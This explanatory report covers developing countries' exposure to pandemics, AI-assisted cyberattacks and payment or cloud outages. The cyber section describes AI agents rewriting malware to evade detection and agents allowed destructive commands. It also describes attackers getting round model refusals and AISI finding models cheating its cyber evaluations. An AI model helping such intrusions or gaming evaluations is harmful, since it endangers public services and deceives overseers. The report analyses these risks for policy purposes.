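Real death rates for patients with and without a bed are hard to measure. In the study by Baker and colleagues, 33 percent of critically ill patients in intensive care died, compared with 16 percent of those on general wards. Doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care, so the higher death rate there does not necessarily mean that the care harmed them.

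### Critically ill patients during COVID-19

The best evidence on critical care in Africa during the pandemic comes from the African COVID-19 Critical Care Outcomes Study. It followed 3,140 adults with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 who were admitted to intensive care or high-care units at 64 hospitals in ten countries, including Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, between May and December 2020. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Explaining Outcomes in Africa* reports that 48.2 percent of them died in hospital within 30 days, against a global average of 31.5 percent.

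*Patient care and clinical outcomes for patients with COVID-19 infection* (2021), published in *The Lancet*, found that deaths were associated with a lack of critical care resources, and also with HIV/AIDS, diabetes, liver disease, kidney disease and how ill patients were on admission. According to UCT News' *Africa has higher death rate among critically ill COVID-19 patients* (2021), one in eight patients had treatment withdrawn or limited, and the researchers thought the shortage of resources might partly explain this.

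Scarcity may not explain all of the gap of almost 17 percentage points. The comparison patients came from other researchers' studies in Asia, Europe and the Americas, and may have differed in age, health and when they fell ill. Where beds are few, doctors may also admit only the sickest people, which raises the death rate inside the unit. However, the study did not count people who died because they never got a bed.

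Death rates varied a great deal within Africa. *Epidemiology, outcomes, and utilization of intensive care unit resources* reports that 60 percent of 465 patients died in intensive care units in Libya, and *Clinical characteristics associated with mortality of COVID-19 patients* reports that 62 percent of 402 died at one hospital in Cape Town. But *Predictive factors of mortality in patients with COVID-19 in Guinea* reports a death rate of only 25 percent among the first 140 patients in a Guinean intensive care unit, about the same as in an early Italian study. South Africa is much richer than Guinea, so a country's wealth is a poor guide to the death rate in any one unit.

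### Why many poor countries recorded few deaths

Africa has weak health systems and about 14 percent of the world's people, but it had less than 3 percent of reported COVID-19 deaths by September 2021. This suggests that the strength of health systems alone does not determine how deadly a pandemic is.

Measures of preparedness also predicted COVID-19 deaths poorly. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries partly on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared both measures with deaths per million people up to July 2020. The correlations were weak but positive (r = 0.31 for the index and r = 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation), so countries rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly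 developed countries fared worse*, most published tests found that the index failed to predict how countries fared.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, partly defends the index. Among major European Union countries and the United Kingdom, those with higher scores at first tended to have more deaths (r = 0.52). This relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths (r = −0.55). The early results may therefore have reflected where the virus arrived first. But these countries are all fairly rich and have old populations, so the reversal is only weak evidence that the index works for Malawi or Bolivia.

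Under-counting partly explains why countries that score well on the index also recorded more COVID-19 deaths. Good laboratories raise a country's score and also help it detect infections and deaths that a country with few tests would miss. Whatever the official counts showed, antibody surveys suggest that 38 percent of people in Juba, in South Sudan, and 41 percent in Bukavu, in eastern Congo, had caught the virus by late 2020.

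Estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, avoid some of this problem. In 2022 WHO estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide for 2020 and 2021. Middle-income countries accounted for 81 percent of them, high-income countries for 15 percent and low-income countries for 4 percent. Roughly 9 percent of the world's people live in low-income countries, so on these figures the poorest countries had fewer excess deaths per person than the world as a whole. However, the estimates for low-income countries are uncertain, because many of them do not register most deaths and the researchers had to rely on statistical models.

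Age is probably a more important reason. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people than to young ones, and low-income countries have young populations. That protection depends on the disease. In Congo's Ebola outbreak, children made up 28 percent of confirmed cases by early November, and 72 percent of infected children under five died. A pathogen that was most dangerous to children would do more harm in a country with many children, and an engineered pathogen might be dangerous to them.

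Some African countries also had experience with epidemics, and health workers who knew how to trace contacts. This would help against other pathogens, but only to a limited extent. The 2026 Ebola outbreak is Congo's seventeenth, and the country still missed it for a month, partly because its usual test was for the type of Ebola it knew best.

Hospital capacity can still matter even though the index failed. The index was meant to predict how a whole country would fare, which depends heavily on how many people catch the disease and how old they are. In the African critical care study, which covered people who were already very ill, a lack of resources was associated with death. A young population could keep the number of critically ill COVID-19 patients low without improving those patients' chances of survival. If a pathogen made many young people critically ill, poor countries would lose the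 advantage of a young population and still have few beds.

### Waiting for vaccines

Britain began vaccinating people against COVID-19 on 8 December 2020. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, made its first delivery, to Ghana, only eleven weeks later, on 24 February 2021, but the first shipments were small. In early 2022 about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with most people in rich ones.

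This was partly because others made the vaccines and had first claim to them. Africa imports more than 90 percent of its medicines, vaccines and other health products, according to AP's *Ebola and hantavirus have Africa talking ‘health sovereignty’ as donor support fades* (2026). Africa CDC wants the continent to make 60 percent of its vaccines by 2040. Northeast Herald's *The next pandemic might hit some cities harder* cites a report for UNAIDS, the United Nations agency on HIV, which found that poor countries had repeatedly struggled to get vaccines and emergency finance, leaving outbreaks uncontrolled for longer.

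No country had an approved vaccine against the Bundibugyo type of Ebola. The existing Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, targets the Zaire type and does not reliably protect against Bundibugyo. Health workers reportedly began giving an experimental vaccine to patients' contacts, and to the contacts of those contacts, on 30 November, more than six months after Congo declared the outbreak. A new engineered pathogen would also have no approved vaccine anywhere at first. Once there was one, poor countries might have to wait longer for it while the countries that make it supply their own people.

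### Aid cuts and the Pandemic Fund

Many developing countries have relied on foreign aid for the early steps of outbreak control, and that aid has fallen. Africa CDC says development aid to the continent dropped from about $26 billion in 2021 to $13 billion in 2025. An opinion article in The Standard, *This is Africa's turning point on health security*, puts the fall in health aid over the same years at 70 percent, though the two figures may count different kinds of aid.

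American aid to Congo fell from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $431 million in 2025, and came to $21 million in the first months of 2026, according to Guardian figures in Attack of the Fanboy's *Professor Kavanagh watched US aid to the DRC fall* (2026). The United States also left WHO, cut its disease control agency and dissolved USAID, its development agency.

Aid workers say these US funding cuts delayed detection of the Ebola outbreak. *US funding cuts have hampered response to the deadly Ebola crisis* (Kent and Hansler, 2026) reports that the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, blames the delay on weakened disease surveillance in eastern Congo. A senior State Department official denied that the cuts caused the delay, saying no USAID employee or programme in the region would have detected the virus.

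The best-documented causes of the delay were the wrong test, badly handled samples and a late alarm, all of which could have happened without aid cuts. More surveillance workers might have noticed the deaths sooner or insisted on a second test, but nobody appears to have measured how many days the cuts added to the delay. The cuts' effect on the response is easier to see. An International Rescue Committee official told Reuters that Ituri had almost no protective suits left for medical staff.

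African governments have not made up the difference. In 2001 they promised to spend at least 15 percent of their budgets on health, but only Rwanda, Botswana and Cape Verde are on track. Bafana (2026), in *Africa's Health Defenses Have Improved But Its Funding Has Not*, reports that African countries are nonetheless getting better at detecting and preventing health threats, according to a new Africa Health Security Index. This is encouraging, but the global index's record is a reason to be cautious about what such scores predict.

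The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, was set up in 2022 to help fill the gap. It gives grants to low- and middle-income countries, mainly for disease surveillance, laboratories and health-worker training. In the worked example, this spending would reduce the number of patients instead of adding beds, so it should help most in very large outbreaks. The fund could pay for the kind of laboratory that Bunia lacked in April 2026.

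Preparation of this kind costs much less than a large emergency. WHO and Africa CDC say they need $1.576 billion to fight Bundibugyo across Africa for six months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026). That is more than the United States gave Congo for all purposes in 2024.

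## AI-assisted attacks on weakly defended infrastructure

AI-assisted cyberattacks are already happening, unlike AI-assisted biological attacks, and several have hit developing countries. In most known cases, the attackers stole data. There is much less evidence of AI-assisted damage to critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure stops essential services such as power, water, hospitals and government records. Estimates of what such an attack might do have to draw on tests on simulated networks, the data thefts, and older attacks that shut down public services without any known help from AI.

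### How an attack unfolds

An attacker first looks for a weakness, such as a flaw in a program or a default password that was never changed. The attacker uses it to get into one computer, then moves through the network to more important ones until they have an administrator's powers. They can then copy the organisation's data, or lock or delete it so that work stops. Ransomware is software that locks data so that criminals can demand money for the key. The victim afterwards has to remove the intruder, rebuild machines and restore the data.

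| Stage | What AI makes cheaper | What normally interrupts it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness | Checking many organisations at once | Patching, and keeping control panels off the public internet |
| Getting in | Writing deceptive messages and trying known weaknesses | A second proof of identity at login |
| Moving through the network | Making sense of unfamiliar systems | Accounts with few powers, and staff who watch for odd activity |
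| Theft or disruption | Sorting stolen data and writing malicious software | Limits on bulk downloads, and backups out of the intruder's reach |
| Recovery | Little for the attacker | Working backups, spare engineers and paper procedures |

Attackers already use AI throughout this sequence. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The most common use, found in 67.3 percent of the accounts, was building attack tools such as malicious software. The analysis covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so attackers in general may use AI differently.

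AI can help attackers without discovering new flaws. Azerbaijan's cybersecurity agency says that AI tools used against organisations there exploit familiar weaknesses, including default passwords and outdated software, according to 1news.az's *Cyberattacks on local organizations using artificial intelligence recorded in Azerbaijan*. The agency advises organisations to update software, change passwords, require a second proof of identity and monitor their logs. This was good advice before AI, but an organisation that ignored it might have gone unnoticed for years when attackers had to look for victims by hand.

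AI also makes attacks faster. In November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that connects to AI models and automates several stages of an attack. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals* reports that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

Faster attacks hurt organisations that cannot pay people to watch their networks at night. Suppose a ministry has security staff only from nine to five on weekdays. An attack that takes three days will always overlap with working hours, because the longest gap in staffing is the 64 hours of a weekend. An attack that takes three hours has about a two-in-three chance of finishing while nobody is there if it starts at a random time, and is almost certain to if the intruder waits until Friday evening.

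Recovery depends mainly on whether the victim has backups and enough people to rebuild the machines. The attacker's speed matters less, because a slow human attacker can destroy a backup as thoroughly as an AI model can.

### Tests on a simulated network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has run the most informative tests of whether AI can carry out a whole attack. It built a simulated company network on which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic initially gave only to selected organisations through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing.

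AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

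With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three successes to six could be luck. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But the later version also completed a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version failed it every time. This makes real improvement more likely, although the earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its ability in the industrial part was not tested.

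These networks had no staff looking for intruders and no software to block them, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access, but leaves open whether it can attack well-defended ones.

Defenders could make a large difference because an attack with many steps gives them many chances to notice it. If each of the 32 steps had a 5 percent chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack, the attacker would get through only about 19 percent of the time. With a 10 percent chance at each step, that falls to about 3 percent. Real steps are not equally noticeable, and a model that detected the monitoring might behave more carefully, but even mediocre monitoring can protect a system well if someone responds to the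 alarms.

The simulation had no defenders, which makes the tests a poor guide to attacks on a large American bank. They are a better guide to attacks on a water company with two computer technicians and no monitoring, where an intruder could go unnoticed. The comparison is still imperfect. The simulated network had only about 20 machines, and its designers had made sure there was a way through it. An attacker would first have to get into a real utility's network, which may include old equipment that behaves unpredictably and may not be connected to the pumps.

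AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to treat individual scores with caution. It had also said it would build tests against active defenders, but none of the posts it had published by late October presented one.

### AI in real attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a September 2025 operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) explains that some independent researchers disputed the account because Anthropic had published no technical traces for others to check. Check Point Research considers a later attack in Mexico better documented because investigators recovered records of the attacker's actions.

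The Mexican attack ran from December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and breached nine government agencies. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to the security company Gambit Security, cited in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* reports that the victims included the federal tax authority, the civil registry and the water utility of Monterrey, a city of several million people. *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a statement that Anthropic investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved.

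Gambit Security says the attackers took 195 million identities and tax records. That is more than Mexico's population, so the figure must include duplicates or records of people who have died or moved away. Sources disagree about whether one person or a small group was responsible, but either way it took very few people less than three months to break into nine agencies. The reported damage was theft, and the water utility's presence on the list does not mean that anyone lost water.

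Spies have used AI against developing countries too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, that used Claude at every stage of its operations. The group used stolen login details to enter the network of a North African government's technology authority, then took over the server that managed the authority's accounts. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. When security software detected the group's malicious programs, its AI agents rewrote them until they were no longer detected. Defences that depend on recognising known programs are therefore less useful against such a group.

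Hackers used an AI agent to help them spy on Tajikistan's national railway from at least mid-August to early October 2026. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one railway employee's login details also got them into the system that ministries use to exchange official letters. The hackers stole more than 2,000 documents related to national security, according to *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI to steal Tajik government documents, researchers say* (Satter). The agent ran mainly on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and its operator could give it orders by phone. CloudSEK, the Singaporean security company that discovered the operation, links the hackers to Kazakhstan with medium confidence but does not link them to the Kazakh government.

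The hackers in Tajikistan had extensive access to the railway's network for weeks and had configured their agent to carry out some destructive commands without asking first, but they did not stop any trains. Someone with the same access and a different aim might have caused a shutdown. The published accounts do not describe how the railway separates its office computers from its signals, so it is unclear whether a shutdown would have stopped trains or only ticket sales.

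Attackers without government backing can now reach many countries at once. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* describes one person, apparently in Taiwan, who targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. In Thailand, the agents found 489 targets across 45 universities but took data from only three of the universities. Commercial models repeatedly refused to carry out the attacks themselves, so the hacker turned to weaker models on rented computers. AI companies' safeguards evidently made the campaign harder but did not stop it.

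None of these cases shows how much AI helped the attackers. Hackers were stealing government databases long before AI, and nobody knows how far these attackers would have got without it. Many of the accounts come from companies that sell security products or AI models, which have commercial reasons to emphasise the danger or how well they dealt with it. CloudSEK and the company that found the Taiwanese hacker each discovered their case because the attacker had left a server open to the internet, so the known cases may overrepresent careless attackers.

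Broader claims about AI and cybercrime are harder to interpret. iAfrica's *ISS*, which summarises an analysis by the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, cites an INTERPOL figure that 55 percent of reported cybercrime in Africa is AI-enabled. That figure could include fraud in which a chatbot only corrected the spelling in an email. The same analysis quotes a technology executive who says that fully automated attacks have not quite arrived. Anthropic likewise found that people still chose the targets and reviewed what their AI agents had stolen, even where the agents did most of the work in between.

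### Four attacks that stopped public services

Four older attacks on public bodies in three middle-income countries show what can happen when an intruder shuts systems down. Investigators have not attributed any of them to AI, so the attacks are evidence about vulnerability, not about AI's abilities.

In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry with ransomware. For about two months the ministry lost its systems for filing taxes and clearing customs. Customs officers went back to paper while goods piled up at the border. A widely repeated estimate put the cost to businesses at about $30 million a day, but multiplying this figure by the length of the outage would probably exaggerate the total, since the paper procedures got some trade moving again. The government refused to pay a ransom that rose from $10 million to $20 million, and President Rodrigo Chaves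 declared a national emergency.

At the end of May another group, Hive, attacked Costa Rica's social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. The fund switched off its digital health records, and hospitals had to reschedule tens of thousands of appointments. The fund said its main databases had survived. Much of the delay therefore came from cleaning and rebuilding computers. The United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft helped Costa Rica respond, and the United States later promised the country $25 million to strengthen its cyber defences.

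South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service does the testing for public clinics and hospitals, which serve about 80 percent of the population. On 22 June 2024 attackers deleted parts of its computer system, including parts of its backups. The laboratories could still analyse blood, but they could not send results to doctors automatically, so staff telephoned the urgent ones. The disruption lasted weeks, and press reports in July put the backlog at more than six million tests. The service brought in outside security specialists to help it rebuild. The main harm, which is hard to express in money, was that doctors had to treat patients without knowing their test results.

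The South African attack came during an outbreak of mpox, a viral disease. That outbreak was small, but an attack on laboratories during a large one could cause the kind of delay that Congo suffered when its samples went untested. Such an attack could make the outbreak worse even if the attacker had not planned for the two to coincide.

Two days before the South African attack, ransomware disabled a national data centre in Surabaya, Indonesia, that more than 200 government bodies depended on. Airport immigration systems failed and travellers queued for hours. The immigration service was working again within days after moving to a commercial cloud provider, but other services took weeks. The head of the country's cybersecurity agency told parliament that 98 percent of the data in the centre had no backup. Backups had been available, but they were optional and some agencies had not budgeted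 for them. The government refused to pay the $8 million ransom, and in early July the attackers apologised and released the decryption key for free.

Indonesia's losses had more to do with a budget decision than with the sophistication of the attack. Attackers would not have needed AI to cause them. Keeping a copy of the data in another building would have done more to limit the losses than better AI defences, which might not have prevented them.

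These cases do not prove that developing countries recover more slowly than rich ones, because they are well known for being severe. Conti also attacked Ireland's health service in May 2021. Ireland is very rich, and Conti gave it the decryption key without payment, but it still needed about four months to restore all its systems. A fair comparison would record how long outages lasted after many similar attacks in rich and poor countries. Many victims never report an attack, so the data would be hard to collect.

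### What cybersecurity scores leave out

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, scored 194 countries in its 2024 Global Cybersecurity Index on their laws, technical institutions, organisation, training and cooperation with others. It found that 139 had an active national team for responding to computer incidents, leaving 55 without one.

The index's top tier of 46 countries includes poorer countries such as Bangladesh, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania. It also includes Indonesia, even though the index came out less than three months after the attack on the Surabaya data centre. The index draws heavily on governments' answers to a questionnaire that predates the attack. More importantly, it measures whether a country has institutions and rules, which Indonesia had, rather than whether government agencies back up their files.

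In a 2023 International Monetary Fund survey of 51 mostly emerging and developing economies, 42 percent of financial supervisors had no dedicated regulation on cybersecurity or technology risk, and 68 percent had no specialised unit for it in their supervision department. Even where a rule exists, there may be nobody with the expertise to check whether banks follow it. The survey covers only finance, and a country's banks may be much better protected than its hospitals.

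South Africa's government promised a state-led cybersecurity coordination centre about a decade ago, but it still does not exist, according to iAfrica. A privately led centre does exist, but banks and government bodies pass on warnings informally, and systematic sharing is slow. An index that gives credit for published policies might not reflect these gaps at all.

National cybersecurity scores are less useful for predicting the harm from an attack than knowing how many days a hospital takes to install an urgent patch, whether anyone responds to alarms at night, and when a ministry last tested restoring its files from a backup. No international index appears to collect this information for most countries. The scores may still help donors find countries that lack a response team, but a high score is weak evidence that a country is safe.

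### Whether poorer countries have less to lose

For cyberattacks, there is a serious objection to the first claim, that developing countries would suffer more. People in poor countries use fewer online services, and criminals who want money have good reason to target richer countries. A hospital in Germany can pay a larger ransom than one in Malawi and loses more when its computers stop. Some recent AI-assisted attacks fit this pattern. The Taiwanese hacker's campaign exposed patients' heart readings and ambulance video in Taipei, and attackers using ARTEX stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

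For a while after a clinic moves from paper records to computers, it can still fall back on paper during a cyberattack, as long as its staff remember how. It loses this protection when the forms run out or when the work grows beyond what people can do by hand. South African laboratories could telephone a few urgent results but not millions of routine ones. Costa Rica could clear some goods on paper, but not at the speed its importers relied on.

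Governments are also putting services online quickly. About 45 African governments now run digital systems for delivering public services, according to the analysis summarised by iAfrica.

The argument that criminals prefer rich victims depends on attacks being expensive. An attack is worth attempting when the chance of success multiplied by the likely payment exceeds its cost. If hackers' time is scarce, they will spend it on the richest victims. AI reduces the time each attempt takes, so they can attack poorer victims too.

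AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length attempt at a 32-step attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far through the attack as the others. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older.

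Suppose a criminal has a 1 percent chance of extracting $2,000 from a small clinic. The expected income is $20, so an attempt that costs $85 or $46 would lose money on average. An attempt with the cheaper model costs $1.19 and would be profitable even if it succeeded only a tenth as often, because it would still bring in $2 on average. These payment and success rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out the work of negotiating, hiding the money and avoiding arrest. Some attackers pay even less for AI. According to IBTimes UK, Amazon's decoy systems recorded campaigns that used stolen login keys to run commercial models at someone else's expense.

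Open-weight models also remove some of the obstacles AI companies create for attackers. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but that asking again a few times was enough to make it comply. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It made this comparison before any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview, so the comparison can't show how long that will take. If the gap stays near seven months, a hospital that takes a year to replace an outdated system will still be exposed when attackers can download a model as capable as today's best.

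Some attackers want something other than money. The hackers in Tajikistan were after government documents, and the country's poverty did not deter them. A government that wanted to disrupt a poorer neighbour might even prefer to attack a power company with few engineers, because the outage would last longer.

The objection is therefore strongest for ransomware in the least digital countries. It is weaker for espionage and sabotage, and for countries like Indonesia and Costa Rica, which have put essential services online and have enough money to attract criminals. All three countries whose services failed in 2022 and 2024 were upper-middle-income at the time. Falling costs would probably extend ransomware to poorer victims, but the evidence so far concerns only prices and incentives, since nobody has published a count of AI-assisted attacks by national income. A country with few computers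 can also lose essential services if an attack stops a foreign payment or cloud company it depends on.

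## Economies that depend on a few payment, cloud and network providers

Platform dependence means that much of an economy relies on a few payment, cloud, software or network providers, often foreign ones. When one of them fails, hundreds of institutions can stop working even though their own computers are undamaged. This happens when the institutions share a component that has stopped and have no alternative that works without it.

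The damage from a provider's failure depends on how few providers serve the market (concentration), how fast and how far the failure spreads to those who rely on the provider (coupling), and what people can use instead (substitutability). Where one mobile-money company dominates, concentration is high, but an outage would do little harm if most people carried enough cash. A country with fifty banks could still lose service from all of them at once if they rented the same software, that software failed, and they had nothing else to run on.

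The best-documented recent failures began with ransomware, a probable underwater landslide, a faulty software update and a routine server upgrade. AI caused none of them, but an AI-assisted attack on the same providers would spread through the same connections, so these failures give some idea of how far the damage could reach.

### The attack on a supplier to small Indian banks

C-Edge Technologies is an Indian company that runs banking and payment software for cooperative and regional rural banks. In late July 2024, ransomware infected some of its systems. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which operates the country's main retail payment systems, responded by disconnecting C-Edge. NPCI's *Interruption in retail payments* (2024) says it did this to prevent a larger impact on the payment system, when it knew only that C-Edge had "possibly" suffered an attack.

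A ransomware attack left customers of nearly 300 Indian banks unable to transfer money electronically or withdraw cash from ATMs. These banks made up one-fifth of India's roughly 1,500 cooperative and regional rural banks, which mostly serve people far from the big cities (Kalra, *Small Indian banks back online after ransomware attack, payments authority says*).

The ransomware never reached the banks' own infrastructure, according to NPCI (2024). Their customers lost service because NPCI had cut off C-Edge, the banks' only route to the payment system. A senior official said the affected banks accounted for less than 1 percent of payment volume, so NPCI interrupted a small part of the system to protect the rest. Nobody knows whether the ransomware would have spread if NPCI had waited.

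C-Edge isolated the infected machines, an independent forensic auditor scanned the rest, and NPCI reconnected the company on 1 August. The Week's *NPCI re-establishes connectivity with C-Edge after ransomware attack* (2024) dates the start of the outage to 29 July, but Kalra reports that the banks went offline on 31 July.

The security company CloudSEK said the attack had mainly hit Brontoo Technology Solutions, a firm that works with C-Edge. If so, village banks depended on a partner of their supplier that the banks' managers may never have heard of.

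The same official said on the Wednesday, while the banks were still cut off, that nobody had reported a financial loss. This suggests that the criminals had not emptied any accounts. But the statement is little guide to the costs for a shopkeeper who lost two days of sales or a farmer who could not pay for fertiliser, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of those costs. The figure of 1 percent also doesn't show how unevenly the outage affected customers. Those with a second account at a large bank could carry on as usual, but those whose only account was with a rural cooperative needed cash at home or a shop that gave credit.

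Isolation worked because the failure was at the edge of the system and NPCI could cut it off. If NPCI's own systems failed, India would have no larger healthy network to protect by disconnecting them.

### What a day without M-Pesa or UPI would interrupt

Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, runs M-Pesa, which lets people hold and send money by phone. M-Pesa handled 27.4 billion transactions worth KSh 23.6 trillion in the six months to September 2026, according to Radio Generation's *M-Pesa breaks Sh100 billion revenue barrier as Safaricom profit hits Sh58.2bn* (2026). That is about 150 million transactions a day, worth KSh 129 billion, or roughly $1 billion. Radio Generation's *Safaricom customer base reaches 63.6 million as M-PESA users rise 11.6%* (2026) puts M-Pesa's monthly active customers at 42.3 million.

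In Safaricom's last financial year, 36.8 percent of transactions were in its smallest payment category, "kadogo". Kenya's communications regulator, quoted by Business Today, says such payments support the everyday cash needs of households, informal businesses and very small firms. An outage would stop people from buying vegetables or paying a bus fare, as well as from paying rent.

Kenyans have alternatives to M-Pesa, but these are small or hard to reach during an outage:

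- Airtel Money, the main rival, is growing. TechCabal's *Kenya adds 9 million mobile money users but the easy growth is over* (2026) reports that M-Pesa's market share fell from about 95 percent in 2023 to below 90 percent in 2025. When purchases of Airtel phone credit through M-Pesa ran late, customers could still buy it through Airtel Money, according to Kahawatungu's *Airtel Reports Delays in Airtime and Bundle Purchases Via M-Pesa*. That helps only people who already have money there, because nobody can move a balance out of M-Pesa while M-Pesa is down. Safaricom still has 89.1 percent of mobile-money subscriptions, according to The Star (2026).
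- Card payments at shop terminals came to KSh 297 billion in the whole of 2025, according to WeeTracker's *Kenya’s Card Payments Creep Higher, Encroaching On Mobile Money & Cash* (2026). M-Pesa moves that much in less than two and a half days.
- Cash works during an outage, but many people get theirs from mobile-money agents, who handled KSh 7.5 trillion of it in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Eastleigh Voice's *CBK data shows decline in mobile money agent cash volumes* (2026). An agent cannot pay out against an M-Pesa balance when the system is down, so cash is a good substitute mainly for those who withdrew it beforehand.

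M-Pesa occasionally fails. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that customers across Kenya had trouble making payments from about two in the morning on 28 October 2026. Safaricom confirmed a "system issue" but did not immediately give a cause or say how many people it affected.

India's equivalent is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a National Payments Corporation of India system that moves money instantly between bank accounts. *UPI volume grows 21% in November* (Kawale, 2026) reports an average of 824 million payments a day in November 2026, worth Rs 1.04 trillion. UPI connects 758 banks, so a person can easily switch between them, but all of them would lose UPI if the central system stopped.

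In the first half of 2026, UPI carried 86.7 percent of India's payments by number but only 9.6 percent by value, according to central bank figures in Mint's *UPI transactions rise 21% to 24.72 billion in November* (2026). Companies make their largest transfers through a separate system, which could keep working if UPI failed. Shoppers would have a harder time. NPCI, which runs UPI, also runs an older instant-transfer service, IMPS, but it handles only 11.59 million payments a day, according to Free Press Journal's *Scan, Pay, Repeat! India's UPI Transactions Surge 21% To 24.72 Billion* (2026). IMPS would have to grow seventyfold to replace UPI, and an attack on NPCI might disable both.

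### Delayed payments and lost output

The value of a day's payments greatly overstates what an economy would lose in a day's outage. Kenya produces around KSh 17 trillion of goods and services a year, or KSh 47 billion a day. M-Pesa moves almost three times that amount daily, because the same money changes hands repeatedly. For example, an employer pays a worker, who sends part of the wage to her mother, who buys maize with it. Payments also include gifts to relatives, which are not output. Transfers between individuals came to KSh 8.66 trillion in 2025, according to Capital FM's *Kenya’s mobile money users hit 51.4mn* (2026).

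A rough estimate of the real loss needs two more quantities:

lost output = daily output × days × share that needs the platform × share never made up

Suppose that half of Kenya's output depends on M-Pesa. After a one-day outage, people make most of their planned purchases a day late, and only a fifth of the affected output is lost permanently, such as bus rides, cooked meals and casual labour. The loss is KSh 47 billion of daily output × 1 day × 0.5 × 0.2, or KSh 4.7 billion, which is less than 4 percent of the payments interrupted. In a ten-day outage, small firms run out of money to restock, so suppose that the share lost permanently rises to 60 percent. The loss is then KSh 141 billion, thirty times that of the one-day outage. Both shares are invented, but they illustrate why ten one-day outages would probably do less damage than a single ten-day one.

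In November 2016, India's government cancelled banknotes that made up 86 percent of the cash in circulation, and new notes took months to arrive. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and other economists estimated that the shortage reduced economic activity by at least 2 percentage points in that quarter. The loss was serious, but small for an economy that had run mostly on cash. People adapted by delaying purchases, buying on credit and using bank transfers. An outage that also stopped bank transfers would leave them fewer ways to adapt.

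### Cables and foreign software

On 14 March 2024, four submarine cables broke off the coast of Côte d'Ivoire, probably because of an underwater landslide. More than ten African countries lost much of their internet capacity. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, measured connectivity at about 4 percent of normal in Côte d'Ivoire at one point and about 25 percent in Ghana. The four cables had different owners, so the region appeared to have several suppliers, but all four cables crossed the same stretch of seabed. Damage to cables in the Red Sea a few weeks earlier had reduced capacity on the other side of the continent.

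Network companies moved traffic to undamaged cables, including Google's Equiano, and much of the service returned well before ships finished the repairs, which took weeks. Countries with landing points for several cables had more alternatives. The effect of a cable cut on a service also depends on where its servers are. A payment system that runs on servers inside the country may keep working, while a bank that rents servers in Europe can lose contact with them even though they are still running.

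Four months later, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed more than 8 million Windows computers around the world. The failure spread quickly because the update installed itself on customers' machines within minutes or hours. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which is slow where technicians are scarce. However, poorer countries also had fewer machines running CrowdStrike's fairly expensive software.

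The Microsoft outage of 12–14 November 2026 lasted more than 24 hours. A routine capacity upgrade set off a series of server failures that disrupted businesses, hospitals, courts and airlines in at least 74 countries, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026). The remaining servers could not keep up. Microsoft warned that restarted services might fail again as soon as users returned, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026). The outage mainly affected programs that relied on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email and calendar system, while other features and most messaging and meetings in Teams kept working.

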